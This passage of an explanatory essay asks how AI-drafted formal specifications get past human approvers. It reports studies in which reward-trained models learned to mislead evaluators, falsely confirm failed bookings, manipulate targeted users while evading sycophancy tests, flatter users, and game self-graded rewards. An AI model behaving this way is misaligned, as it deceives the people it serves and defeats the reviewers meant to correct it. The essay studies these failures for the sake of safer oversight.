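Nearly every adequate proposal is approved within five attempts, but an approved proposal now has only about a 60% chance of being adequate. Allowing five attempts lowers that chance as much as tripling the false approval rate of a single review would. To keep the overall false approval rate at 20% over five attempts, each review could miss only about 4.4% of faulty proposals.

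Assuming that reviews are independent could overstate or understate the risk of approving a faulty proposal. A reviewer who has found a fault will look for it again, and many proposers will correct it. But if the proposer learns from each rejection what this reviewer checks, the chance of a miss may rise. If it rose from 20% to 60% in steps of ten points over five reviews, the chance that the reviewer would approve a faulty proposal in at least one of them would be 93%.

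### Training against human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure with real people whether training raises the false approval rate. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a *reward model* to imitate people's judgements, then train the language model to get high scores from it. Wen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

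In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to judge the answer. The team tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

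After training, correctness barely changed but approval went up. The false approval rate also rose on items the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Rise in approval | False approval before | False approval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

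With the programming figures, the chance that an approved program is correct in the Bayes example above would fall from 75% to 65%. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the model's faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, and they were harder to check by reading because they had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their mistakes fooled people far less often.

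These figures need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never received the story. The model being trained received only a short fragment of it, and GPT-4o estimated that about 86 to 88% of these fragments didn't contain enough to answer the question. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, only to sound correct. In their own runs of the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

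When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model, gave both models the full story and added step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they restored the cuts but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly moved. It didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original pattern. They repaired only the reading task with the general reward, and they didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut off and that a tight length limit may have pushed the model towards dense code. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that limiting the information was deliberate, although the original paper doesn't mention this.

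The criticism is convincing for ordinary RLHF, and the size of the effect is probably inflated. But a specification reviewer without a full statement of the need is much like a judge without the story, and their score reflects little of $V$. Selecting proposals on such a score mostly increases their appeal. The repaired experiment suggests that the same kind of training can improve quality if the judge has what it needs to recognise it.

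### Feedback from people the model can recognise

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll helped lead an earlier project that demonstrated this in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. The settings included therapy-like conversations, political questions and help with bookings. Although the starting model had safety training, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the software tool always failed and users disliked hearing so, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

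In the therapy setting, the team then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and encouraged harmful behaviour with them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Averages hide this kind of targeting. If 49 reviewers in 50 miss a fault 20% of the time and one misses it every time, that one reviewer raises the average false approval rate only from 20% to 21.6%.

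Williams and colleagues also tried filtering the training data with another model that vetoed harmful conversations, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination. That is harder for a filter to catch because each message looks like harmless advice.

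All of these results come from simulated users, some of whom the team designed to be easy to exploit. Williams and colleagues also point out that paid annotators are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it and can only learn tricks that work on average. Specification approvers are more like users in this respect, since the same few people may review many drafts.

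A milder version appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them when an honest answer would have contradicted them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

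OpenAI's review before the launch failed to catch the sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had a test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and OpenAI sided with the users and launched it. Approval had been a reward in training and was then used as a check in the trial, so the trial had much the same blind spot as the training. The expert testers were the closest thing to an independent audit. OpenAI published no measurements of how much each change contributed, so we can't tell from this case how strong the effect of the ratings was by itself.

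### Why agreement wins

Sycophancy matters for specifications because reviewers ask leading questions. A nurse might ask, "So this keeps it to 10 ml in any hour, right?" A sycophantic proposer would say yes, and she would be more confident in approving a formula that limits the amount only within each clock hour.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when selection makes such answers more common. Let $g$ be 1 if a response has some property, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $U$ be the share of the model's possible responses that score no higher than this one. If a reward model picks the best of $N$ responses, the frequency of the property changes by

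$$N\cdot\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big)$$

Suppose that half of all responses agree with the mistake and that their average percentile is 55, compared with 45 for those that correct it. The covariance is then $0.5\times0.5\times0.10=0.025$, so picking the better of two responses raises the share that agree from 50% to 55%. As $N$ grows, the result depends increasingly on the highest-scoring responses. A few sycophantic responses with extremely high scores can then reverse the outcome even if corrections score better on average, much like the rare trick earlier. If the model almost never agrees with the mistake, the covariance is close to zero and selection has little to amplify. Training to maximise reward follows a similar rule.

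The team took factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set increased sycophancy, and on the rest it reduced sycophancy. Selecting for approval therefore favoured the truth on most questions, which fits the simple model better than the view that optimisation always makes responses less truthful.

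Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because a rater who shares the prompt's mistake will prefer to see it confirmed. They didn't test this. If they are right, there is reason for concern when clinicians approve the formulas for their own requests, although they also know best what they meant.

In one study, people also gave higher ratings to a less accurate assistant. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions and no extra training. After a simulated user repeatedly pushed wrong answers, a version told to put accuracy before agreement answered 81.9% of questions correctly, compared with 59.6% for a version without special instructions and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic one. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with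 one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without special instructions.

The accurate version also more often left people less confident in their own opinion, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6%. An approver reading a faulty draft may need to lose confidence, but a proposer trained on satisfaction would learn to avoid causing that. Making the ordinary version more sycophantic didn't improve its ratings, so this pressure may level off. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and they couldn't separate the effects of disagreement from those of a cooler tone. Disagreement and tone may also be hard to separate in training. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for a kinder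 tone also made models more sycophantic.

Competition between proposers could add to the pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win over audiences in simulated markets, elections and social media. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF shifted two Llama models towards indifference to the truth. An organisation that invites several AI systems to submit rival specifications and rewards the winner would set up a similar contest.

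### Training on formal text

None of these experiments had people approve formal specifications. The programming task of Wen and colleagues is the closest, since a program is also a formal text that reviewers test with a few easy cases. But in that task, the problem statement and its full test suite already defined correctness. Two studies from 2025 trained models on formal or formally checkable output, but used machines to judge it.

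*FormaRL* (2025) trained a model to do autoformalisation, the machine translation of natural language into a formal language. The model earned a reward when its output passed two checks. One tested whether the output was valid formal syntax, and in the other a language model judged whether it meant the same as the original mathematical problem. When the researchers removed the syntax check, the model soon began to copy sentences from the problem into its answer, which kept the meaning but did not formalise it. With both checks in place, they compared the judge's verdicts with a manual review and found no sign that the model had learned to fool the judge.

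In *RLSR* (2025), a model graded its own answers to arithmetic puzzles while a formal verifier scored them separately. The researchers tried four versions of the grading instructions. Under the looser versions, the model's grades diverged from the verifier's scores as the model found ways to earn high grades from itself for wrong answers. Under the most explicit version, training went much as it did when the verifier gave the reward.

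Both results suggest that a well-specified check can remain reliable under this kind of training, at least at the small scale of these tests. However, the judge had the whole requirement for the puzzles and maths problems, and with a dose limit it may not. A request for "at most 10 ml in any 60 minutes" gives the judge enough information to reject the clock-hour formula. If the nurse had written "10 ml an hour", the formula would match her words, and the same judge could reasonably pass it.

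## How a proposed specification can be wrong, and whether reviewers notice

Anyone can inspect a formal specification, but someone still has to notice its faults, and a successful proof doesn't help with that. To see why, write $W$ for the set of behaviours that the world model allows once the system is running, and $S$ for the set that the specification accepts. The proof shows that $W\subseteq S$, meaning that every behaviour in $W$ is also in $S$. But people care about $E$, the behaviours that can really occur, and $R$, the behaviours they would accept. They want $E\subseteq R$, which follows from the proof if two further conditions hold:

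$$E\subseteq W\qquad\text{and}\qquad S\subseteq R$$

The verifier doesn't check whether the world model includes everything that can happen, or whether the specification accepts only what people would accept. People usually find out when a specification is too strict, because the proof fails or the system refuses to do useful things. When it is too permissive, everything appears to work, so nobody has a reason to check it again.

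### Faults that leave a proof valid

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that only the user can settle whether a specification is right, because the intent exists only in the user's head. Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, gives the example of a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists, $a$ and $b$. It banned repeats in the result $r$ and also required that

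$$\forall x:\ x\in r\Rightarrow(x\in a\wedge x\in b)$$

This property is too weak, although expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It requires everything in the result to be in both lists but doesn't require the result to contain anything, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Replacing $\Rightarrow$ with $\Leftrightarrow$ fixes this.

A property can also be vacuously true, because its precondition (the condition under which it applies) never holds. Suppose that a lift must not move with more than 800 kg on board, and the draft requires that

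$$\forall t:\ L(t)>800\Rightarrow\neg\,\text{Move}(t)$$

where $L(t)$ is the reading from a load sensor with a scale that ends at 500. The reading never exceeds 800, so the property is true of every lift, including one with no overload protection. The formula and the description of the sensor are both reasonable by themselves, and a reviewer has to put them together to see the problem.

Sometimes a draft omits a requirement altogether. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, describe a specification for sorting a list which requires only that the output $r$ be in order:

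$$\forall i<j:\ r_i\le r_j$$

If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program can ignore its input, return an empty list, and still satisfy the specification. It should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This omission is harder to spot than a wrong symbol, because every line in the draft is correct.

The formal text may also define a word differently from its everyday sense. Lahiri considers a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A draft might contain the definition

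$$\text{Kept}(x)\Leftrightarrow\text{count}(x)=1$$

and refer to "kept" numbers from then on. A reviewer who expected one copy of each number could easily approve the later clauses, because they read the same under either definition.

Finally, the world model may contain a false assumption. Suppose the controller of an infusion pump has to keep the true volume delivered, $d$, to at most 10 ml, and stops the motor when its sensor reads 9.8 ml. The world model assumes that the sensor's reading $m$ is accurate to 2%:

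$$|m-d|\le0.02\,d$$

The true volume is then at most $9.8/0.98=10$ ml, and the proof succeeds. If the real sensor can be wrong by 10%, the patient may receive up to $9.8/0.9\approx10.9$ ml. The formal text doesn't show the sensor's real error, so someone has to test the sensor against a more accurate instrument. A run-time monitor that relies on the same sensor won't detect the error either.

A draft can fit more than one of these descriptions. The clock-hour limit from earlier is too weak, and it also arguably defines "hour" in a way the clinicians didn't intend.

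### Proved theorems that were weaker than intended

A machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification sometimes proves a weaker theorem than people intended. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) found 60 such cases while building a benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems. Each problem comes with an English description, a Rust program, a formal specification, and a proof for Verus, a verifier for Rust. The team wrote the first 91 by hand. For the rest, a coding agent based on GPT-5.3-Codex drafted the specifications and most of the proofs, and human experts reviewed each specification for soundness (it accepts every correct program) and completeness (it accepts no incorrect program).

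The team then tested the *postconditions*, the parts of the specification that constrain the output. They paired valid inputs with wrong outputs and checked whether the postcondition rejected each pair. In one problem, the program must find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return $-1$ twice if the number isn't there. The postcondition didn't require each returned position to be either $-1$ or non-negative, so it accepted nonsensical answers such as $-9$ and $-8$. The program and its proof were correct, but the theorem didn't rule out those answers.

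Xie and colleagues sent all 60 incomplete postconditions back to the agent for revision. Their test could handle 85% of the postconditions, and people reviewed the rest by hand. Such a test finds a fault only if a wrong output in the test set exposes it, so 60 is probably an undercount.

### How often models write faulty specifications

Xie and colleagues also asked ten models to write specifications for these problems from the English descriptions. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 57%. Failures in such a test can include drafts with invalid syntax and drafts that reject correct answers. Both are easier to catch, so the 43% failure rate doesn't measure how many drafts a reviewer would have missed.

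In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a faulty specification lets a faulty program through. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, 903 of them known to be incorrect. They gave three models each program and its requirement in English, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. An incorrect program should fail verification against a specification that matches the requirement.

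| Model | Incorrect programs that got a faithful specification | Incorrect programs that verified | Correct programs that verified | Chance that a verified program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 3.7% | 25.2% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 24.3% | 7.6% | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24.6% | 9.2% | 14.6% | 61% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it using Bayes' rule, assuming that half of all programs are correct. A successful proof against a specification from GPT-5.4-mini raises the chance that the program is correct only from 50% to 61%. A proof against one from GPT-5.5 is much stronger evidence, even though that model wrote faithful specifications barely more often, because its unfaithful ones usually made verification fail. Those failures waste effort but don't lead to a program being approved.

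Across the three models, 185 specifications let an incorrect program pass verification. Wang and colleagues classify 74 of these as too weak and 111 as "misled", meaning that the model had copied the program's wrong behaviour into the specification. The same error could occur whenever the proposer has seen the system that its specification will be used to check. For example, a model that has just written a controller may describe what the controller does instead of what people need.

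Wang and colleagues also found that showing models the requirement can make verification harder. Correct programs verified in 22.7% of cases when the models saw only the code, but in 18.5% when they also saw the requirement. In one problem, the requirement defined the size of a diamond-shaped pattern step by step, each size in terms of the one before. When GPT-5.5 saw the requirement, it wrote a step-by-step specification that the verifier couldn't prove automatically. When it saw only the code, it copied the formula $2n(n-1)+1$ from the program, and the proof succeeded at once. Developers who generate many specifications and keep those that verify will therefore tend to select ones that mirror the program. This is harmless when the program is correct, as it was here, but defeats the purpose of the check when the program is wrong.

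The share of faithful specifications in this study is uncertain. The researchers switched off the models' thinking mode and classified specifications by running test cases, a method that agreed only moderately with human judgement. They couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications. Many of these were complex, and some may have been faithful. The two columns on verification don't depend on this classification.

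A high verification rate for AI-written programs can be misleading when the specifications contain very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 and a standard set of 164 short programming tasks to reproduce an existing method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those, the verifier had confirmed basic properties, such as that the program terminates, but nothing general about whether its answers are right. The example in the model's prompt had no postcondition either, and the model may have imitated it, so this result isn't good evidence of how well the model can write specifications.

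Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own method, which rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to a separately written specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Incorrect specifications are an obvious possible cause, although errors in the tests or in translating Dafny to Rust could also explain some failures.

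In the same study, 1,316 of the programs written for VeriContest problems both verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed the benchmark's checks on the specification. In the other cases, the model had written a working program under a specification that, according to those checks, didn't match the task. Some of the mismatches may concern preconditions, and the team tested only one model. But the result suggests that approvers could miss a bad specification when the program works, because testing the program doesn't reveal the fault. The fault would matter if developers later replaced the program with one that a stronger optimiser had produced against the same specification.

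Other evidence is more favourable. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report on a verifier that their company, Asymptotic, built. They restated 1,007 VeriContest specifications in their own specification language, 768 with a conventional program and 239 with agents running on Claude Opus 5.5. Test suites validated 658 of them. An AI agent then reviewed most of the rest and found none that was wrong or weaker than the original, but it checked two groups, with 178 specifications between them, only through samples of 20. The original specifications were already formal, so there was much less to misunderstand. The contrast with the other results suggests that most faults arise when English is translated into logic.

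These rates may change as models improve. In the same report, Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems derived from the problems, with a median time of 3.4 minutes and a median cost of $1.20 per proof. Xie and colleagues had reported a best score of 14% for writing proofs on the benchmark, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because Serbanuta and colleagues used a different verifier and gave the model many attempts. Still, progress on proofs has been very fast, and newer models probably also write better specifications than GPT-5.5. However, a model can use a proof checker to find out when a proof is wrong, and no equivalent exists for specifications. Amster and colleagues' benchmark includes 182 small Dafny examples with deliberate mismatches between the English and the formal text, and all of them pass verification.

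### Whether people notice

Researchers often claim that formal specifications are human-interpretable, but they have rarely tested this. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about what happens over time. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

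Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 adults. They used signal temporal logic (STL), which can express numerical limits and deadlines. For example,

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(\text{distance}>1)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}(\text{at flag})$$

means that the distance stays above 1 at every moment from 0 to 30 ($\mathbf{G}$, "globally") and that the player is at the flag at some moment in that period ($\mathbf{F}$, "finally"). Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, along with a specification for the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether this was because no plan could satisfy it or because some plans that did would lose. A specification without the first half of the formula above could be invalid, for instance, because it would allow the player to run into an opponent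 on the way.

Participants each judged 30 specifications by reading the formulas and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50%.

The participants leaned towards "valid". They were right significantly more often than wrong on valid specifications, and wrong significantly more often than right on specifications that allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large, at about 0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations. Siu and colleagues call this *affirmation bias*, the tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is. They suggest that people may look for one plan that wins and stop when they find it, although a specification is valid only if every plan that satisfies it wins. For an approver, this bias is worse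 than the opposite one because it raises the false approval rate.

Experience with formal methods helped a little. The rank correlation between participants' familiarity with the field and their score was 0.279, or roughly 8% of the variation in ranks. The 13 participants classed as familiar with the field were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. A team therefore can't use an expert's confidence to decide which approvals need a second look.

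Siu and colleagues also presented some specifications as indented English text or as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but neither format significantly changed their accuracy. This suggests that the symbols weren't the main difficulty, since a person can understand every line of a rule and still miss the worst outcome it permits.

### Asking people to show their work

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people think harder about what a specification permits. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a similar game as either valid or invalid. A control group simply answered. Two other groups first had to draw three paths that satisfied the specification and won if they wanted to answer "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost if they wanted to answer "invalid". In one of these groups, software also rejected any path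 that didn't satisfy the specification.

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, compared with 50% for guessing. The control group scored 62%, the group that drew paths without feedback 66% and the group with feedback 67%. These differences weren't statistically significant, even though the groups that drew paths spent about twice as long on the task. Each group had only 13 to 15 members after the researchers excluded people who gave up. A study that small could easily miss a real improvement of ten points, so drawing paths could still be useful, although the study rules out a dramatic benefit.

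Without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew didn't satisfy the specification, which means many people had misread it. But when a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They had understood the rules well enough to find several ways to win, and those examples seem to have convinced them that the specification was safe. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Approvers should likewise look for ways the robot could fail while still satisfying the specification.

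In this second study, Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of whether the specification was valid, so they didn't reproduce the first study's affirmation bias. They found no significant effect of experience with formal methods either. The study was small, and the rule that "valid" required three examples and "invalid" only one may have discouraged hasty approval in two of the groups. However, Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-analysed data from an earlier study of temporal logic. People had more trouble recognising that a sequence of events violated a formula than that it satisfied one.

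### Misconceptions among students and researchers

In that earlier study, *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues examined linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler relative of STL without numerical deadlines. They began the project after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years they surveyed three classes of students (90, 57 and 11 participants) and 29 researchers who had used LTL before, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods.

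In one study, students and researchers translated linear temporal logic (LTL) into English, translated English into LTL, and decided whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. Participants made errors in all three tasks, and the two groups made similar ones. Some errors came from misunderstanding the operators. For example, the formula "$x$ until $y$" is true only if $y$ eventually happens, but in everyday English, "keep the door shut until someone rings" doesn't imply that anyone will ring. People also tend to assume that the door will open after the ring, but the formula can be true even if the door stays shut. A reader who relies on the everyday meaning of "until" could therefore approve a formula that doesn't mean what they think it does.

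Participants in Greenman and colleagues' research made the most errors when translating English into LTL. This favours AI proposers, which take over the translation and leave people to read the result. But validating a specification takes more than reading it correctly. Participants had to say what a short formula meant or whether one sequence satisfied it, while an approver has to consider every sequence that a specification allows.

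Familiar words can mislead even trained readers. Siu and colleagues cite older experiments by Rick Vinter with computer scientists who knew Z, another specification language. When a formula referred to real-world things, participants tended to reason from what they knew about those things rather than from the formula. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did. A proposer could trigger this kind of reasoning by giving variables reassuring names, such as "safe dose", without changing the logic.

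### How far the results apply to expert teams

The accuracy figures of 45% and 65% are poor estimates of how an expert team would perform. Most participants were members of the public who learned the notation minutes before the test. They worked alone for a small payment, with no domain knowledge to draw on and, in most conditions, no software to help them. In a hospital or a power company, several engineers might spend weeks on a specification that one participant judged in a few minutes.

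On the other hand, the experiments were easier than real reviews in several ways. The longest specification had fewer than 100 symbols, whereas the specifications for the Signal verification reportedly run to thousands of lines. The goal, a win, was clearly stated, so nobody had to work out what users wanted. Participants were told that a specification might be invalid, and half the specifications in the first study were, which gave them more reason to be suspicious than a long run of good drafts would. Nobody had selected the faults for their ability to get past reviewers, whereas training an AI on approvals might select for such faults.

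VeriContest provides a more realistic test of experts. Its reviewers were specialists looking for exactly this kind of fault, and they had a verifier and the original problem, yet at least 60 of the 1,006 specifications they approved (6%) were incomplete. The false approval rate, meaning the share of faulty drafts that were approved, could be much higher. If the reviewers accepted every good draft, the 6% figure implies that they accepted 15% of the faulty ones if 30% of all drafts were faulty, and 57% if only 10% were. Without knowing how many drafts were faulty, we can't tell whether the reviewers were careful or the agent made few mistakes.

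Lahiri describes a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Automated tests of specifications that people had already labelled found three with wrong labels and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors. The labellers had missed all five of these plain mistakes.

Tools also helped specialists who were writing their own formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates dangerous driving situations from an international standard into STL. The team, who had backgrounds in logic, used a debugger that generates examples for a formula, and they report that it helped them refine their drafts and is also useful to beginners. However, they could compare the examples with what they had meant by each formula, which an approver reading an AI's draft often can't do.

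## Deference to machine output when approving requirements

A reviewer who reads formulas well may still approve a faulty one because a machine wrote it and the machine is usually right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching and checking for oneself. Researchers described it first in aviation and later in medicine, where software suggests diagnoses and treatments. Unlike the affirmation bias that Siu and colleagues found in people reading logic, automation bias depends on what the reviewer believes about the source of the answer.

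### How trust replaces checking

Suppose a nurse reviews formulas that an AI drafts for infusion pump dose limits, and the first thirty all look correct. At first she tests each formula against several deliveries. Later she spends less time on each draft because other work needs her attention more, and she starts asking whether it looks reasonable instead of searching for what could go wrong with it. Once she has accepted a draft, she may also discount evidence against it. If a colleague notices an unusually large dose around the top of the hour, she may suspect the pump's sensor before she suspects the formula.

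In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of people working with automated equipment and decision aids. They found that people monitored automation poorly when other tasks competed for their attention, and argued that automation bias depends on attention in a similar way. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found the bias in single tasks too, typically diagnosis, when the machine's answer was hard to verify. Formal specifications are also hard to verify, so removing distractions and competing tasks may not be enough to prevent the bias in reviewers. The evidence Lyell and Coiera reviewed was patchy, though, and few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

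Deferring to a machine can also be a reasonable way to save time. Suppose a share $q$ of drafts is faulty, a careful check costs $c$ hours and catches a fault with probability $d$, and a missed fault costs $L$ hours. Checking is worthwhile when

$$q\,d\,L>c$$

If a one-hour check catches 60% of faults and a missed fault wastes 100 hours, checking saves time on average only if more than one draft in 60 is faulty. With a pump, a missed fault could kill someone, so checking is almost always worthwhile. But the reviewer may not suffer the consequences of a missed fault, and she has to guess the fault rate $q$ from experience. Even if one draft in 20 is faulty, there is a 21% chance that the first thirty are all good. She may also have missed faults in some of those thirty, which would make the AI look more reliable than it is.

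The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Many specification reviews have the same imbalance in effort, because approving often takes one click while rejecting means explaining what is wrong.

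### Following wrong output and missing what it leaves out

An *error of commission* happens when someone follows incorrect output, as when a nurse approves the clock-hour formula because the AI proposed it. An *error of omission* happens when someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, the AI's draft might state the dose limit correctly but not require an alarm when the line is blocked, and the nurse might not notice. An AI checker can also cause omissions. If it flags three possible problems with the units and the nurse resolves them, she may assume the draft is sound.

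Errors of commission can be very common when people have learned to trust a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

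| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The difference between the columns combines the help people got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. The AI was also simulated. Still, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. An AI that proposes specifications could build up trust in the same way through a run of good drafts, even if no one planned it.

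Most studies of this kind predate language models, but *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a recent language model also showed automation bias in their diagnoses.

Training may do less than hoped to reduce automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts and beginners, and in teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions couldn't prevent it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on healthcare, listed training and an emphasis on personal accountability among the measures that may reduce it. Both conclusions can hold if training reduces the bias without eliminating it. Goddard and colleagues also found that workload, task complexity and time pressure affect the bias. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation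 in Health Care* adds trust in the system to the conditions that make it more likely. All of these conditions are likely when a small team reviews the output of many AI agents.

However, people don't defer to machines in every setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine had paid online workers do tasks they had no stake in and knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find the bias had experts do tasks that fitted their jobs, and the studies that did find it under those conditions found much weaker evidence. This is encouraging for specifications if clinicians review dose limits for their own patients, but less so if they have to review logic, which isn't part of their job.

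### Engineers reviewing requirements and code

No published controlled experiment appears to have measured whether people approve more faulty formal requirements when an AI proposes them. The nearest work covers requirements in plain English, ratings of formal specifications, and code review.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 computer engineering students to inspect requirements for two simple video games. Each document had about 40 requirements, and about half contained a "smell", which is a sign of a possible problem, such as a vague pronoun or a number that conflicts with another requirement. Every student inspected one document with ChatGPT and the other without it, a week earlier or later. They had no time limit.

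The students weren't significantly faster with ChatGPT, and they detected smells less accurately. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of smells they found with the share of their reports that were correct, was about 8% lower. The uncertainty ranges of the two conditions overlap, so the true effect could be much smaller. The score doesn't show whether the students missed more smells or reported more false ones, so we can't derive a false approval rate from it. Broccia and colleagues suggest that students may have delegated part of the inspection to ChatGPT instead of engaging deeply with the requirements. That would be automation bias, but they didn't test this explanation.

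Students who began without ChatGPT improved by about 12% in the second session, compared with about 7% for those who began with it. Broccia and colleagues take this as a sign that early help slows learning, which would be worrying if future approvers learn the job with AI help. However, an experiment with two groups and two sessions can't fully separate the effect of starting with ChatGPT from the effect of using it, so this finding is tentative.

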